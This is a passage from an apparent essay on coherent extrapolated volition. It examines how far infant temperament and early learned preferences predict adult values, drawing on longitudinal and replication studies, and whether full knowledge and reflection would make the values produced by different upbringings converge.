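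Parents usually supply the data by answering questions such as how often in the past week the baby cried when a stranger came near. This is cheap, and parents see their children all day. But a mother's answers also reflect her own mood and what she thinks is normal, and parents and teachers often disagree about the same child. Researchers can instead film the child's reactions in a laboratory. *Structural Brain Correlates of Childhood Inhibited Temperament*, which pooled brain scans from several research groups, lists some of these tests. A group at the University of Maryland watched how two-year-olds reacted to a stranger, a robot and a tunnel, and a group in Rotterdam showed three-year-olds a jumping toy spider. Laboratory observers have no stake in the child, but they see it for only an hour or two on one day, when it may have slept badly.

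Even a perfect measure of an infant's temperament would capture some of its family's influence along with the infant's own contribution. *Behavioral Inhibition in the Second Year of Life* found that the mother's anxiety during pregnancy and overprotective parenting both predicted inhibition in the second year, as did the child's earlier temperament.

### Following children to the age of 26

Few early traits predict anything consistently in adults. *Identifying child temperament risk factors from 2 to 8 years of age* reviewed studies that followed children over time and found that most of the evidence for lasting effects concerns irritability, poor control of attention and impulses, and behavioural inhibition.

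The study that started earliest is *Infant behavioral inhibition predicts personality and social outcomes three decades later* (Tang, Crawford and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited infants at four months and assessed 165 of them for inhibition at 14 months, during laboratory play sessions. Of these children, 115 returned at age 15 for a test of how strongly their brains reacted to their own mistakes, and 109 filled in questionnaires at age 26 about their personality, mental health and relationships.

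Toddlers who had been more inhibited tended to become more reserved adults, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, which can be read roughly like a correlation. They also reported functioning somewhat less well with friends and family (−0.23) and more anxiety and depression (0.20), though the link with anxiety and depression held only for those whose brains at 15 had reacted strongly to mistakes. Inhibition predicted fewer past romantic relationships but not education or employment. Ellwood (2020), in *Infants who show heightened behavioral inhibition become introverted and reserved adults*, adds that it didn't predict whether people were married, in a relationship or parents at 26.

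In the US National Institute of Mental Health's press release, *Infant Temperament Predicts Personality More Than 20 Years Later*, Nathan Fox, one of the researchers, spoke of a "profound effect". That seems too strong. About a third of the original group had dropped out by age 26, and with 109 people, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.50. The study also relied on the adults' descriptions of their own personalities. Still, the researchers observed the toddlers directly instead of asking their mothers, so one person's outlook can't have affected both measurements.

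The Dunedin study in New Zealand is much larger but started later. Caspi, Harrington and colleagues (2003), in *Children's Behavioral Styles at Age 3 Are Linked to Their Adult Personality*, followed 1,037 children enrolled from 91% of consecutive births in the city over a year. At age three, each child did 90 minutes of tests with an examiner who knew nothing about the child's history. The examiner then rated the child on 22 characteristics, and the researchers sorted the children into five types.

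| Type at age 3 | Share of children | Behaviour in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted | 40% | Controlled themselves when asked, coped with the stranger |
| Confident | 28% | Very friendly, eager to explore, somewhat impulsive |
| Reserved | 15% | Timid, but kept working at the tasks |
| Undercontrolled | 10% | Restless, impulsive, easily upset |
| Inhibited | 8% | Fearful and easily upset by the examiner |

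The researchers reassessed 96% of the surviving members at 26. Each filled in a personality questionnaire and named someone who knew them well, usually a friend, partner or relative, to fill in another. As adults, the undercontrolled children felt the most mistreated and got upset most easily. The people they named rated them the least agreeable and conscientious. The inhibited children had become unassertive adults who took less pleasure in life, and the confident ones liked leading and taking risks.

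These differences are real but small. By the informants' ratings, undercontrolled children ended up about a third of a standard deviation below average in conscientiousness. If scores within the group followed a bell curve, about 36% of them would still have been more conscientious than the average person. The *F* statistics that Caspi and colleagues report imply that the type assigned at age three accounted for 1% to 3% of the variance in each of the informants' ratings. Sorting children into five types loses some information, and the original ratings may have been noisy, since nobody could find a record of their reliability. In a later test, two examiners rated the same 83 four-year-olds and their agreement was between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggests the method can work well.

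The differences also didn't fade between 18 and 26. The researchers gave the same questionnaire at both ages, and in 58 of 65 comparisons a group's average moved by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Caspi and colleagues suggest that young adults, who can choose their own jobs, friends and places to live, pick surroundings that suit their existing temperament. If that is right, temperament affects people partly by influencing later parts of their upbringing, and the extrapolator has to allow for this when imagining a childhood.

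Both studies assessed temperament only after the first birthday, and Caspi and colleagues point out that much development has already happened by three. Studies that start in the first year, or at the end of it, usually follow children for less time. *Temperament in infancy and behavioral and emotional problems at age 5.5* followed 1,184 French children and found that those who were more emotional at 12 months had more behaviour problems at five and a half. The association shrank by about 30% when the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Peer and familial influences on the association between behavioral inhibition and trajectories* cites a finding by Kagan and his colleagues that about 46% of infants who were very fearful of novelty had anxious symptoms at seven.

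### What a correlation of 0.2 buys

Suppose adults' scores on some trait average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and that an infant measure correlates with the adult score at 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation it explains, which is 4%. What remains uncertain after measuring the infant is

remaining standard deviation = original standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.2, the remaining standard deviation is 15 × √0.96, or about 14.7, a reduction of 2%. Before measuring, the extrapolator would expect 95% of infants to end up between about 71 and 129. For an infant who scored one standard deviation above average, that range would move up three points, to between about 74 and 132, and barely narrow.

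| Correlation | Variation explained | Reduction in the standard deviation | Chance that an infant one standard deviation above average becomes an above-average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 2% | 58% |
| 0.34 | 12% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 13% | 72% |
| 0.87 | 76% | 51% | 96% |

An infant measure would need a correlation of about 0.87 with the adult trait to halve the spread of outcomes. Tang's strongest correlation, 0.34, reduces the spread by 6%. The Dunedin temperament types correspond to correlations between about 0.10 and 0.16.

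An extrapolator might do better than today's psychologists, because a powerful AI with a complete model of the infant's brain wouldn't have their measurement problem. If the infant measure had a reliability of 0.5 and the adult measure 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.2 would imply a correlation of about 0.32 between the traits themselves. The AI could also combine measures. Five unrelated infant traits, each correlating at 0.2 with the adult outcome, would together explain 20% of the variation and cut the standard deviation by about 11%. But nobody knows of five such traits for any adult value, and even this would leave almost all of the range open.

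The small correlations also come from comparing children who grew up in similar places. At 18, 85% of the Dunedin members still lived on the island where they were born. As with Lewontin's corn, the result doesn't show what would have happened in a different environment, and an extrapolator presumably has to consider a wider range of upbringings than Caspi and colleagues measured. So 4% may well be too high once the imagined upbringings include several countries.

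### Reading preferences from looking and reaching

Temperament describes how an infant reacts. Preferences might reveal something closer to what it wants, but infants can't report them, so researchers infer them from behaviour. The oldest method is to show an infant two pictures and time how long it looks at each. In habituation studies, researchers repeat an event until the infant gets bored, then change something and see whether it looks longer. Newborns can control what they hear by sucking on a dummy wired to a tape recorder. From about five or six months infants can reach, so an experimenter can offer two toys and record which one the infant touches.

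Looking is hard to interpret because infants look longer at things they like and also at things that surprise or puzzle them. Reaching seems more like a choice, but an infant may reach for whichever toy is on its favoured side or respond to a slight movement of the parent holding it. Careful laboratories therefore swap the toys' positions and ask the parents to close their eyes.

A second difficulty, more important for extrapolation, is that a test can show a preference in infants as a group while revealing almost nothing about any single infant. In 2020 ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, reported that 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories listened longer on average to the sing-song speech adults use with babies than to ordinary adult speech. The effect was about half the size that earlier published studies had suggested. When seven of the laboratories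 tested 158 infants twice, they found no consistent evidence that the infants who showed the strongest preference the first time showed it again. These results are therefore good evidence of a preference in infants generally but not in a particular infant, and CEV would need the latter because it takes the volitions of individual people as its inputs.

### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reports the experiment with the most obvious bearing on adult values. Infants aged six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes, the Climber, try and fail to get up a steep hill. On some trials a second shape, the Helper, pushed it up from below, and on others a third, the Hinderer, pushed it back down. After the infants had watched until they lost interest, an experimenter offered them the Helper and the Hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds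 and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. In a control experiment, the shapes pushed an object that showed no sign of being alive, and infants had no preference.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom argued that the infants were judging a social act, since the infants had no personal experience of any of the characters. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, they describe the infant as an unaffected and therefore unbiased third party. Hamlin later went further, arguing in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* that people have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains how experience shapes their morality. If she is right, every imagined upbringing would work within the same limits, and the possible adults would vary less than the differences between cultures suggest.

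The original results already gave some reason for doubt. The ten-month-olds looked longer when the Climber approached the Hinderer, as if they expected it to avoid a character that had pushed it down, but the six-month-olds didn't, even though they had all reached for the Helper. *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* recounts a 2012 objection by Damian Scarf and colleagues that the infants' choices might not reflect social evaluation at all. In the original show, the Climber bounced happily after reaching the top, and infants may simply like bouncing. When Scarf and colleagues had it bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the Hinderer. Hamlin answered that the Climber in their version didn't keep its eyes on the top of the hill, so infants couldn't tell that it wanted to get there. She reported that infants chose the Helper when the Climber's gaze pointed uphill, whether or not it bounced.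 Both explanations were plausible. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that about two in three infants chose the helpful character across many such experiments, but also signs that laboratories had been less likely to publish results showing no preference.

ManyBabies then repeated the hill experiment with a plan registered in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports results from 37 laboratories on five continents, which tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and got usable data from 567. When the shapes pushed a Climber, 49.34% of the infants chose the Helper. When the shapes pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The journal published a correction to the paper in 2025.

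| | Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | ManyBabies |
|---|---|---|
| Infants in the main comparison | 28, in one laboratory | Several hundred, in 37 laboratories |
| Chose the Helper | 26 of 28 (93%) | 49.34% |
| Presentation | Live show | Video |

The ManyBabies researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than the earlier work suggested, does not exist, or develops later. The switch from a live show to video may also have mattered, since infants often learn less from screens than from live events. A large fraction of the infants did not finish the test, which is common at this age, and those who did may not be typical. But a preference that 93% of infants have should still appear at least weakly with video, and the replication found no sign of it. The original sample of 28 was too small to distinguish a strong preference from a moderate one exaggerated by chance.

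The result counts against only one experiment. Infants might still evaluate others in ways that the hill test doesn't detect, and children in all seven societies that Blake and colleagues studied came to reject getting less than a peer. Hamlin's moral core could also exist without appearing by ten months. For now, though, an extrapolator can't treat a liking for helpers as an established trait of infants.

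Even if it could, that wouldn't settle adults' disagreements about helping. Almost all adults already approve of helping, but they disagree about who deserves help and what counts as helping. A mother who stops her daughter from marrying a man of another religion may think she is helping, while the daughter may think her mother is hindering her. A preference for the shape that pushes another uphill wouldn't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what is good for the daughter.

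### Preferences that infants have already learned

Some preferences are more reliable than the liking for helpers. Newborns enjoy sweet tastes and grimace at bitter ones, and they turn to follow a simple drawing of a face more than a scrambled one. These preferences seem to depend little on experience. Many others depend on who has cared for the infant, and infants start learning them before birth.

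In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten infants, all under three days old, a dummy that played either their mother's voice or another woman's, depending on how long they paused between bursts of sucking. Eight of the ten changed their sucking to hear their mother more. Newborns in a later experiment did not prefer their father's voice to another man's, which suggests that newborns prefer their mother's voice because they heard it in the womb. DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked pregnant women to read a story aloud every day for the last weeks of pregnancy. After birth, their infants preferred that story to an unfamiliar one, even when a stranger read it.

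Christine Moon and colleagues reported in 1993 that two-day-olds with Spanish- or English-speaking mothers sucked more to hear their mother's language than the other. Over the following months, the range of speech sounds infants can tell apart narrows. Janet Werker and Richard Tees found that most English-learning infants aged six to eight months could tell apart pairs of consonants that exist in Hindi or a Salish language but not in English. By ten to twelve months very few could, while infants growing up with those languages still could.

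In 2006, Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues tested which faces three-month-olds preferred to look at. White infants in Israel looked longer at white faces, and Ethiopian infants in Ethiopia looked longer at African ones. Infants of Ethiopian families in Israel, who saw many faces of both kinds, had no preference. In another study, infants whose main carer was their mother preferred women's faces, while a small group cared for mainly by their fathers preferred men's.

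Julie Mennella and colleagues asked some women to drink carrot juice in the last three months of pregnancy and others to drink water. Months later, when the infants first ate cereal made with carrot juice, those whose mothers had drunk the juice made fewer disgusted faces than the others.

These samples were mostly small too, and the helper experiment is a reason to treat any single result with caution. But the findings on voice, language and flavour agree with each other, and they make sense for a creature that has to learn whom to depend on. The infant, s, and the upbringing, u, therefore already overlap on the day of birth. A French newborn's liking for French is its own preference, and an extrapolator that respected it would favour an upbringing in French. But the infant got that preference from the nearest voice, and nobody chose it on the infant's behalf for any good reason. Moving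 the starting point back to conception would remove the learning, but it would leave only a genome in place of the infant.

These early likings are also easy to replace. A baby adopted abroad at ten months soon prefers its new parents' voices and language. So these likings hardly limit which adults the infant could become, though they are a reason to continue with its present family, at least to spare it distress.

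### Does temperament fix ends or only manner?

The strongest claim about temperament is that it determines what a person ultimately values. The best evidence for it comes from the Dunedin study, which measured traditionalism at age 26 with a scale covering strict child-rearing, conventional morals and restrictions on free expression. Participants who had been undercontrolled at three scored highest, and those who had been confident scored lowest. Informants also rated the adults who had been undercontrolled, reserved or inhibited as less open to new experience. Traditionalism involves opinions about how other people should live, so temperament does bear on values over which adults' volitions conflict.

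Temperament type at age three explained no more than about 2% of the differences on any of the self-reported scales, including traditionalism. The traditionalism scale, like Schwartz's axes, measures attachment to convention without specifying which conventions. If temperament nudged the same restless child towards convention in Dunedin, Riyadh and Stockholm, it would nudge the three adults towards three different moralities. Their questionnaire scores would be more alike, but their views of what is right might be further apart.

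The opposite claim is that temperament affects how people act but not what they want. On this view, a cautious infant becomes a cautious Catholic or a cautious communist, and an extrapolator can ignore the caution when working out the adult's wishes. Tang's results fit this fairly well. Inhibited toddlers became more reserved adults, but they were as likely as others to be married, employed or educated at 26, so they apparently wanted and achieved much the same things.

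Other results don't fit it. Dunedin's confident children grew up to enjoy danger and want to lead, while the inhibited ones preferred safety and were happy for others to take charge. People who want a quiet life or a position of command want it for its own sake. Someone who finds strangers exhausting has a reason to want a small circle of friends, and learning more facts doesn't remove that reason. Temperament seems to influence what people want for their own lives more than what they think everyone owes each other. A 14-month-old's fearfulness could therefore help an extrapolator predict what job the child would like as an adult, but it would help very little with the question in the table for Ana and Ben, whether grown children must obey their parents.

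### Which upbringings suit which infant?

Temperament might also change the effect of an upbringing, so that a home that helps one infant harms another. Thomas and Chess called this goodness of fit. In a 1997 study, Grazyna Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood to age five and measured how far they had taken on rules as their own, for instance whether they kept them when nobody was watching. Among fearful toddlers, gentle discipline with little use of force predicted a stronger conscience later. Among fearless ones, gentle discipline made little difference, and a secure, responsive relationship with the mother predicted conscience instead. So two infants with different temperaments could develop a similar conscience under different parenting. However, the rules they took on were their mothers', and a different mother would have taught different ones.

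Jay Belsky, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg developed a more general version of the idea, called differential susceptibility. It holds that some children are both harmed more by a bad home and helped more by a good one. A reactive infant might have far more behaviour problems than a placid one if both grow up with harsh parents, and fewer if both grow up with warm ones. The older view, called diathesis-stress, holds that vulnerable children do worse than others in a bad home but only about as well in a good one. Thomas Boyce and Bruce Ellis proposed a theory similar to differential susceptibility from research on stress, and popular accounts call the sensitive children orchids and the hardy ones dandelions.

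The evidence is fairly good for temperament and weaker for genes. In 2016, Meike Slagt and colleagues combined 84 studies that had followed children over time. Children with a more difficult temperament suffered more from negative parenting and also benefited more from positive parenting, as the theory predicts. For negative emotionality, the pattern appeared only when researchers had measured it in infancy. Eagerness to approach and self-control showed no consistent pattern. In 2015, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg reviewed 22 randomised experiments on genetic differences. Programmes meant to help had a moderate average effect on children with certain gene variants (a correlation of 0.33) and almost none on the others (0.08). But studies of a few candidate genes have replicated poorly across psychology, and many geneticists would want much larger samples before believing this result.

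The idea that children fall into two kinds hasn't held up well either. Belsky himself, with Xiaoya Zhang and Keith Widaman, argued in 2023 that susceptibility varies by degrees, with most children somewhere in the middle. Showing that an effect differs from child to child takes a large sample, and many older studies had too few children. The studies also include few excellent homes, so there is less data behind the claim that sensitive children gain more in the best homes than behind the claim that they lose more in the worst.

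If the theory is broadly right, temperament narrows the range for placid infants, whose adult selves would differ less from one home to another, and widens it for reactive ones. The extrapolator would therefore be least certain about the most reactive infants. Most of these studies measured behaviour problems and school skills rather than moral or religious beliefs, so this would apply to values only if susceptibility to parenting extends to those beliefs. The Swedish adoption study of voting is a hint that some children's civic habits depend more on the home than others' do, but it didn't measure temperament.

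The research supports ruling out some upbringings. Harsh treatment of a fearful infant predicts anxiety and misconduct, and hardly anyone thinks the adult's volition should depend on whether the extrapolator assumed such treatment. Beyond cases like this, judging whether an upbringing suits an infant requires a standard, and standards vary. In a 1998 study, Xinyin Chen and colleagues compared two-year-olds in China and Canada. The Chinese toddlers were more inhibited on average. Chinese mothers tended to be more accepting of inhibited children, while Canadian mothers tended to be less accepting of them and more inclined to punish them.

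The standard for a favorable temperament can also change with living conditions. In the 1970s, Marten deVries classified Masai infants in Kenya as easy or difficult during a severe drought that was killing much of the cattle their families lived on. When he returned, he could trace 13 of the families. Five of the seven easy infants had died, but only one of the six difficult ones had. The sample is too small to prove anything, but deVries suggested that the difficult infants had cried more and so been fed more.

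## Would full knowledge and long reflection remove the differences?

An extrapolator who can't say which upbringing suits an infant could still get a definite answer if every upbringing led to the same one. This would happen under convergence, where people who start from different values reach the same ones after idealisation. For example, Ana might think at twenty that grown children owe their parents obedience if she had upbringing 1, and think the opposite if she had upbringing 3. If her views converged, both versions of her would agree given enough knowledge and time to think, so the choice of upbringing wouldn't affect the result.

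Partial convergence would help only if it removed most of the effect of upbringing. The invented table put that effect at up to 0.6 and the difference between the two infants at 0.1, on the assumption that both survived idealisation. Suppose the figures instead described ordinary adults who hadn't yet reflected. Reflection would have to remove five sixths of the effect of upbringing, and none of the difference between the infants, to make the two equal. If it shrank both by the same proportion, upbringing would still matter six times as much.

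### Reasons to expect agreement

People often asked Yudkowsky how CEV would force individual volitions to agree. He answered that it wouldn't, and that many disagreements rest on things that extrapolation would remove. People may guess differently about simple facts. They may have solved a problem badly, and would change their minds if they thought better. They may also be acting on impulses that would matter less in the people they wish they were, or on decisions they wouldn't want their volition to include.

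All of these could apply to obedience. One man thinks a disobedient son brings illness on his mother. Another has never noticed that his principle of obedience would oblige him to rob a neighbour if his father told him to. A third values obedience mostly because he enjoys giving orders to his own children, and would be ashamed to realise it. Correcting all three would remove some of the disagreement over obedience, whatever upbringing produced it.

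The case is strongest for errors of fact. Suppose one person thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a village well makes people ill, and another thinks they are 9 to 1 that it doesn't. Both then see five independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the well is bad. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells each of them to multiply:

new odds = old odds × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10

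The first person's odds become 900,000 to 1 and the second's about 11,000 to 1, so both are now practically certain, although they began far apart. The order of the evidence doesn't matter, since the product is the same in any order. But they converge because they agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be if the well were bad. Nobody has explained what evidence would be ten times as likely if grown children really did owe their parents obedience.

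Yudkowsky also argues that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. This is a reason to expect goodwill to count for more than hostility in a collective result. It's a weaker reason to expect goodwill to produce agreement, since the mother who stops her daughter from marrying a man of another religion may love her as much as anyone could.

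Some supporters of CEV hold the stronger view that the procedure draws on needs and dispositions that belong to the human species, so it should give the same result whether it starts from a saint or a sinner, or from a good society or a terrible one. If that were right, the infant's upbringing would not affect the result, but neither would most of what is particular to the infant. A commenter on cousin_it's forum post *Two questions about CEV that worry me* asked what the inputs were for if Archimedes, a murderer and a chimpanzee would produce similar outputs. Another replied that chimpanzees have a different kind of mind and would give a different result. That answers the point about chimpanzees, but two human infants would still be interchangeable.

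### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky didn't claim that everyone would converge. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of morality for people to find, and he allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent. He also worried that only a fifth of people might become kind when extrapolated, while the rest became selfish and outvoted them.

The designers have to write down some definition of volition before the procedure can work out a better one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to "different self-consistent attractors", meaning end points that each look best by their own standard, or may all lead to essentially the same place. If there are several end points, he is content with any of them as long as the result is a good place to live.

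An assumed upbringing is a starting point that someone chooses in advance. An infant raised in a devout home might grow up, reflect for a century and end up with a richer and more consistent devotion, while the same infant, raised without religion, might end up with an equally consistent humanism. Each adult would approve of the thinking that got them there. Yudkowsky's contentment with either of two decent outcomes also seems less reasonable here. Both may be equally acceptable to humanity as a whole, but the question for an infant is which of them it would want.

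He also describes a fallback in which the procedure extrapolates until people's wishes cohere and, if they don't, tries a different order of evaluation before giving up. He keeps the search small and wants a person to check the answer, because a designer who tries enough definitions will eventually find one that produces agreement. The same temptation exists with upbringings, since an extrapolator could make a million infants agree by assuming the same childhood for all of them.

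### What knowledge and reflection have done so far

Nobody has observed an idealised adult, so any evidence has to come from people who know somewhat more than others or have thought somewhat longer. The post about CEV asks whether extrapolating a modern American and Archimedes would give similar results. The idea seems to assume that human values have mostly progressed, but they may only have drifted, and modern values naturally look like progress by modern standards. One reader replied that people use many of the same mental processes for questions of value as for questions of fact, and have become much better at questions of fact.

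Another commenter said that many believers understand they would worship a different god if they had been swapped as newborns, and hold their faith no less strongly for knowing it. A third thought that this understanding does weaken people's convictions, at least if they were raised in a religion that claims to be for everyone, but that very few people have it. Both are impressions, though the first fits common experience. An idealised adult would know that their beliefs depend on their upbringing, but knowing this doesn't reliably make people give up those beliefs.

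Survey evidence also weighs against convergence. In 2024, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed four decades of World Values Survey data and found that countries' values had moved further apart on average, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, while schooling and access to information increased. But these countries had propaganda, poverty and other conditions that idealisation would remove, so the findings can't rule out convergence once they were removed.

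Philosophers have spent longer than most people thinking about ethics, but in a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers they divided fairly evenly among the three main families of theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties or by the virtues they express. They agreed much more on some practical questions. About four in five, for example, thought abortion permissible in ordinary cases. But most work in similar universities in a few rich countries, so part of that agreement may come from similar upbringings.

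### Can one person compare all their possible lives?

Philosophers have objected to idealisation for reasons that have little to do with infants. They object to ideal advisor theories, also called full information accounts of a person's good. Norlin (1995) notes that the ideal advisor must grasp the person's possible lives in imagination as well as in thought.

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) begins with examples that make the account attractive. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. These cases are like Fred and the two boxes. Loeb's third example is slightly different. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard loses some enthusiasm on learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.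 This matters only because the philosopher cares about money, and how much a person cares about money depends partly on how they grew up.

The difficulty begins when the options are whole lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which one person could take in every point of view she would have in each of her possible lives.

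1. To compare two lives properly, a person must know what each would be like to live, which takes more than a description.
2. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A convent feels different to a woman who believes in God and likes silence than to one who doesn't.
3. Different lives need different characters, and some of these exclude each other.
4. So nobody can have all the characters at once, and there may be no single person who knows what every life is like and can compare them.

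Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* raised the same problem in 1994, using the example of a first kiss. Someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next as a person who has never kissed anyone, so trying to learn what they are all like prevents them from gaining some of that knowledge. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that the limits which idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

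An extrapolator with enough power might avoid this by letting someone live each life in turn, erasing the memories in between and restoring them all at the end. But whoever receives the restored memories will have one character and will find some of them foreign. With an infant, the extrapolator could give one Ana the memories of both a devout and a secular childhood. She would then be a third person with an unusual childhood of her own, not a neutral judge between the other two Anas.

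Rosati also doubts that the judgements of our fully informed selves have authority over us. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati's complaint is that the account identifies a person with her current motives, and so can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the account can include them. This seems right for most adults. If a lazy man admires hard work, the idealisation can take account of both his laziness and his admiration. But an infant doesn't yet have any ideals for the account to include.

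### What Sobel thinks idealisation is for

Sobel (2009) still defends idealisation in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, responding to the philosopher David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good for a person should prefer improved desires to actual ones. Enoch compared improving desires to replacing a watch's battery. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading settled what time it was, a better battery couldn't make the reading more correct. In the same way, if a person's desires settle what is good for her, it seems that improving them couldn't make them more correct.

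Sobel answers that people can be right or wrong about what an option would be like. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the testers clean her palate between flavours and vary their order, so that she responds to the taste of the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste. They needn't have any view about which flavour ought to win. Similarly, someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are badly matched, wants a different marriage from the one she would get. On this view, idealisation makes a desire respond to the thing as it really is.

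This seems a good answer to Enoch, and it applies to infants in simple cases. Sobel says that a person who would love pineapple benefits from eating it even if he has never tasted it and has no desire for it. The same holds for an infant who would enjoy pineapple. The extrapolator only has to predict how an existing palate will respond, although early feeding influences even that. A life of prayer is a harder case, because whether Ana would find it satisfying depends on her upbringing. An accurate forecast would be that she loves it after one upbringing and finds it empty after another, and in both cases she would be responding to the life as it really is. Sobel also says that his defence leaves other serious criticisms of informed desires unanswered, including the problem of comparing lives.

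### The order in which arguments arrive

Two people who eventually learn everything may still disagree because they learned it in a different order. Many philosophers who favour idealisation accept that this could happen. Suppose Ana will hear one argument that she owes her parents obedience because they fed her for years, and another that nobody can owe a debt for something they never asked for. Each is persuasive to someone with no settled view, but a person who has accepted one will use it to judge the other.

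If Ana hears the argument about feeding first, she concludes that some debts arise without consent and rejects the argument about consent as too simple. If she hears the argument about consent first, she concludes that being fed creates gratitude but no debt. Either way, she ends up knowing both arguments. Unlike the two people with the well, she can't multiply the evidence together, because the argument she hears first changes how much weight she gives the other.

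An upbringing largely determines the order in which a person encounters arguments. By the time the extrapolator gives the imagined adult full information, some arguments have already influenced that adult for eighteen years. The extrapolator could try every order and see whether the results agree. If they do, the problem disappears. If they don't, the extrapolator needs a rule for choosing among the orders, and choosing the best one presupposes the answer that the extrapolation is meant to find.

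### Who decides which idealisation to use?

Besides more information, idealisation requires deciding whether the imagined adult should reflect calmly or passionately, how to balance general principles against strong reactions to particular cases, and which changes of mind count as learning and which as damage. Philosophers sympathetic to idealisation have doubted that any set of answers is privileged unless it rests on the person's own attitudes. There seem to be three ways to justify a set of answers.

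The extrapolator could look for a procedure best for anybody. The most promising candidate is giving the person full information, since they would then be missing no facts. But if facts alone don't determine what to want, having all of them leaves the person's conflicts unresolved. A being that knew everything would also be so unlike the person that its authority over them is doubtful, just as few people would ask a vastly more knowledgeable version of a dog whether its owner should put the dog down.

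Another way to choose the idealisation is to use the person's actual attitudes about how to think. Someone who trusts quiet reflection more than excitement gets an idealisation with plenty of quiet reflection. This respects the person, but people are often torn about how to make up their minds, and they can be wrong about it. For example, a man might sincerely endorse never reading anything that could shake his beliefs.

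Using the attitudes the person would have after idealisation would correct such mistakes, but this is circular, because we would have to choose an idealisation before we could know those attitudes. Requiring the final person to approve of the procedure hardly helps, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could easily regard the brainwashing as the moment they saw the truth.

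Combining the last two partly works for an adult, whose views about good thinking can correct each other. An infant has almost no such views. It can show that it is tired or wants to look at something else, which might just count as a preference about when to stop thinking, but it has no opinion about calm reflection or about whether principles should outweigh feelings. The extrapolator can use the parents' opinions instead, or those the imagined adult learned during the assumed upbringing. The upbringing therefore supplies both the values to be idealised and the standards for idealising them, so E itself depends on u.

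Childhood is a problem for these theories because an ordinary upbringing seems to fail one test for brainwashing. One might distrust any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message, such as a drug that makes people believe the next thing they hear. People become attached to their home town and family by a process of this kind, and would have become attached to others if they had grown up elsewhere. Hardly anyone thinks this makes love of one's family a delusion. House and colleagues found something similar with norms, since children everywhere seem ready to learn whatever the adults around them consider right. If we accept the test, we must distrust most of what an infant will come to value, but if we reject it, we can't use it to distinguish an upbringing from Arbital's pill that makes people approve of murder.

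One response is to tolerate some vagueness. Perhaps a person's possible idealised selves disagree about a great deal, but almost none of them want to torture cats or fill the universe with helium. What they agree on would still be a good guide for the person now. This works for infants too, although it favours the values that nearly every upbringing produces, and people already agree about most of those.

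### Morality as a local inheritance

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* goes further than these objections by rejecting the idea that people have a shared moral core with local customs added on top. It draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, the little that people from very different cultures could all accept, and thick morality, the detailed morality of one culture, including its manners, loyalties and sacred things. Walzer argues that people grow up with a thick morality rather than learning the thin part first. They usually can't tell which parts outsiders share, because violations of the local parts feel just as wrong.

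The paper also argues that no single correct way of reasoning is accepted by everyone. Communities have different norms about which arguments count, and these norms change. Many communities won't accept a long chain of hypothetical steps as a reason to act, partly because the reasoner's own interests can influence the steps. Extrapolation is such a chain, so an adult from one of these communities might reflect carefully, by their own standards, and refuse to follow the procedure to its conclusion.

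This makes convergence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The paper mainly explains how societies with deep disagreements hold together, and real people's disagreement about how to reason doesn't show that they would still disagree if they understood why. Some standards of reasoning also work across cultures. For example, people everywhere can find out that a bridge won't carry a lorry. The claim about moral feeling is a stronger reason to doubt convergence. If the adult can't tell the thick parts of their morality from the thin ones, more knowledge may teach them the difference without making them care less about the thick parts.

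Recent writing on AI also leaves this question open. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that what makes up a good life varies with culture, personal development and circumstances, but cites a large study in which close social ties and childhood experiences mattered across many countries. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued in 2025 that people shouldn't count on most of humanity converging on the correct moral view and acting on it, and put more hope in bargaining between groups that still disagree.

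### Sorting the questions

How plausible convergence is on a question depends mostly on whether people disagree about it because they are mistaken about the world or because they are attached to different things.

| Question | What people's disagreement mostly rests on | Would idealised adults agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it bad for an infant to be in pain? | Hardly anyone disagrees | Almost certainly |
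| Should a village punish a woman for causing illness by witchcraft? | A false belief about illness | Very probably |
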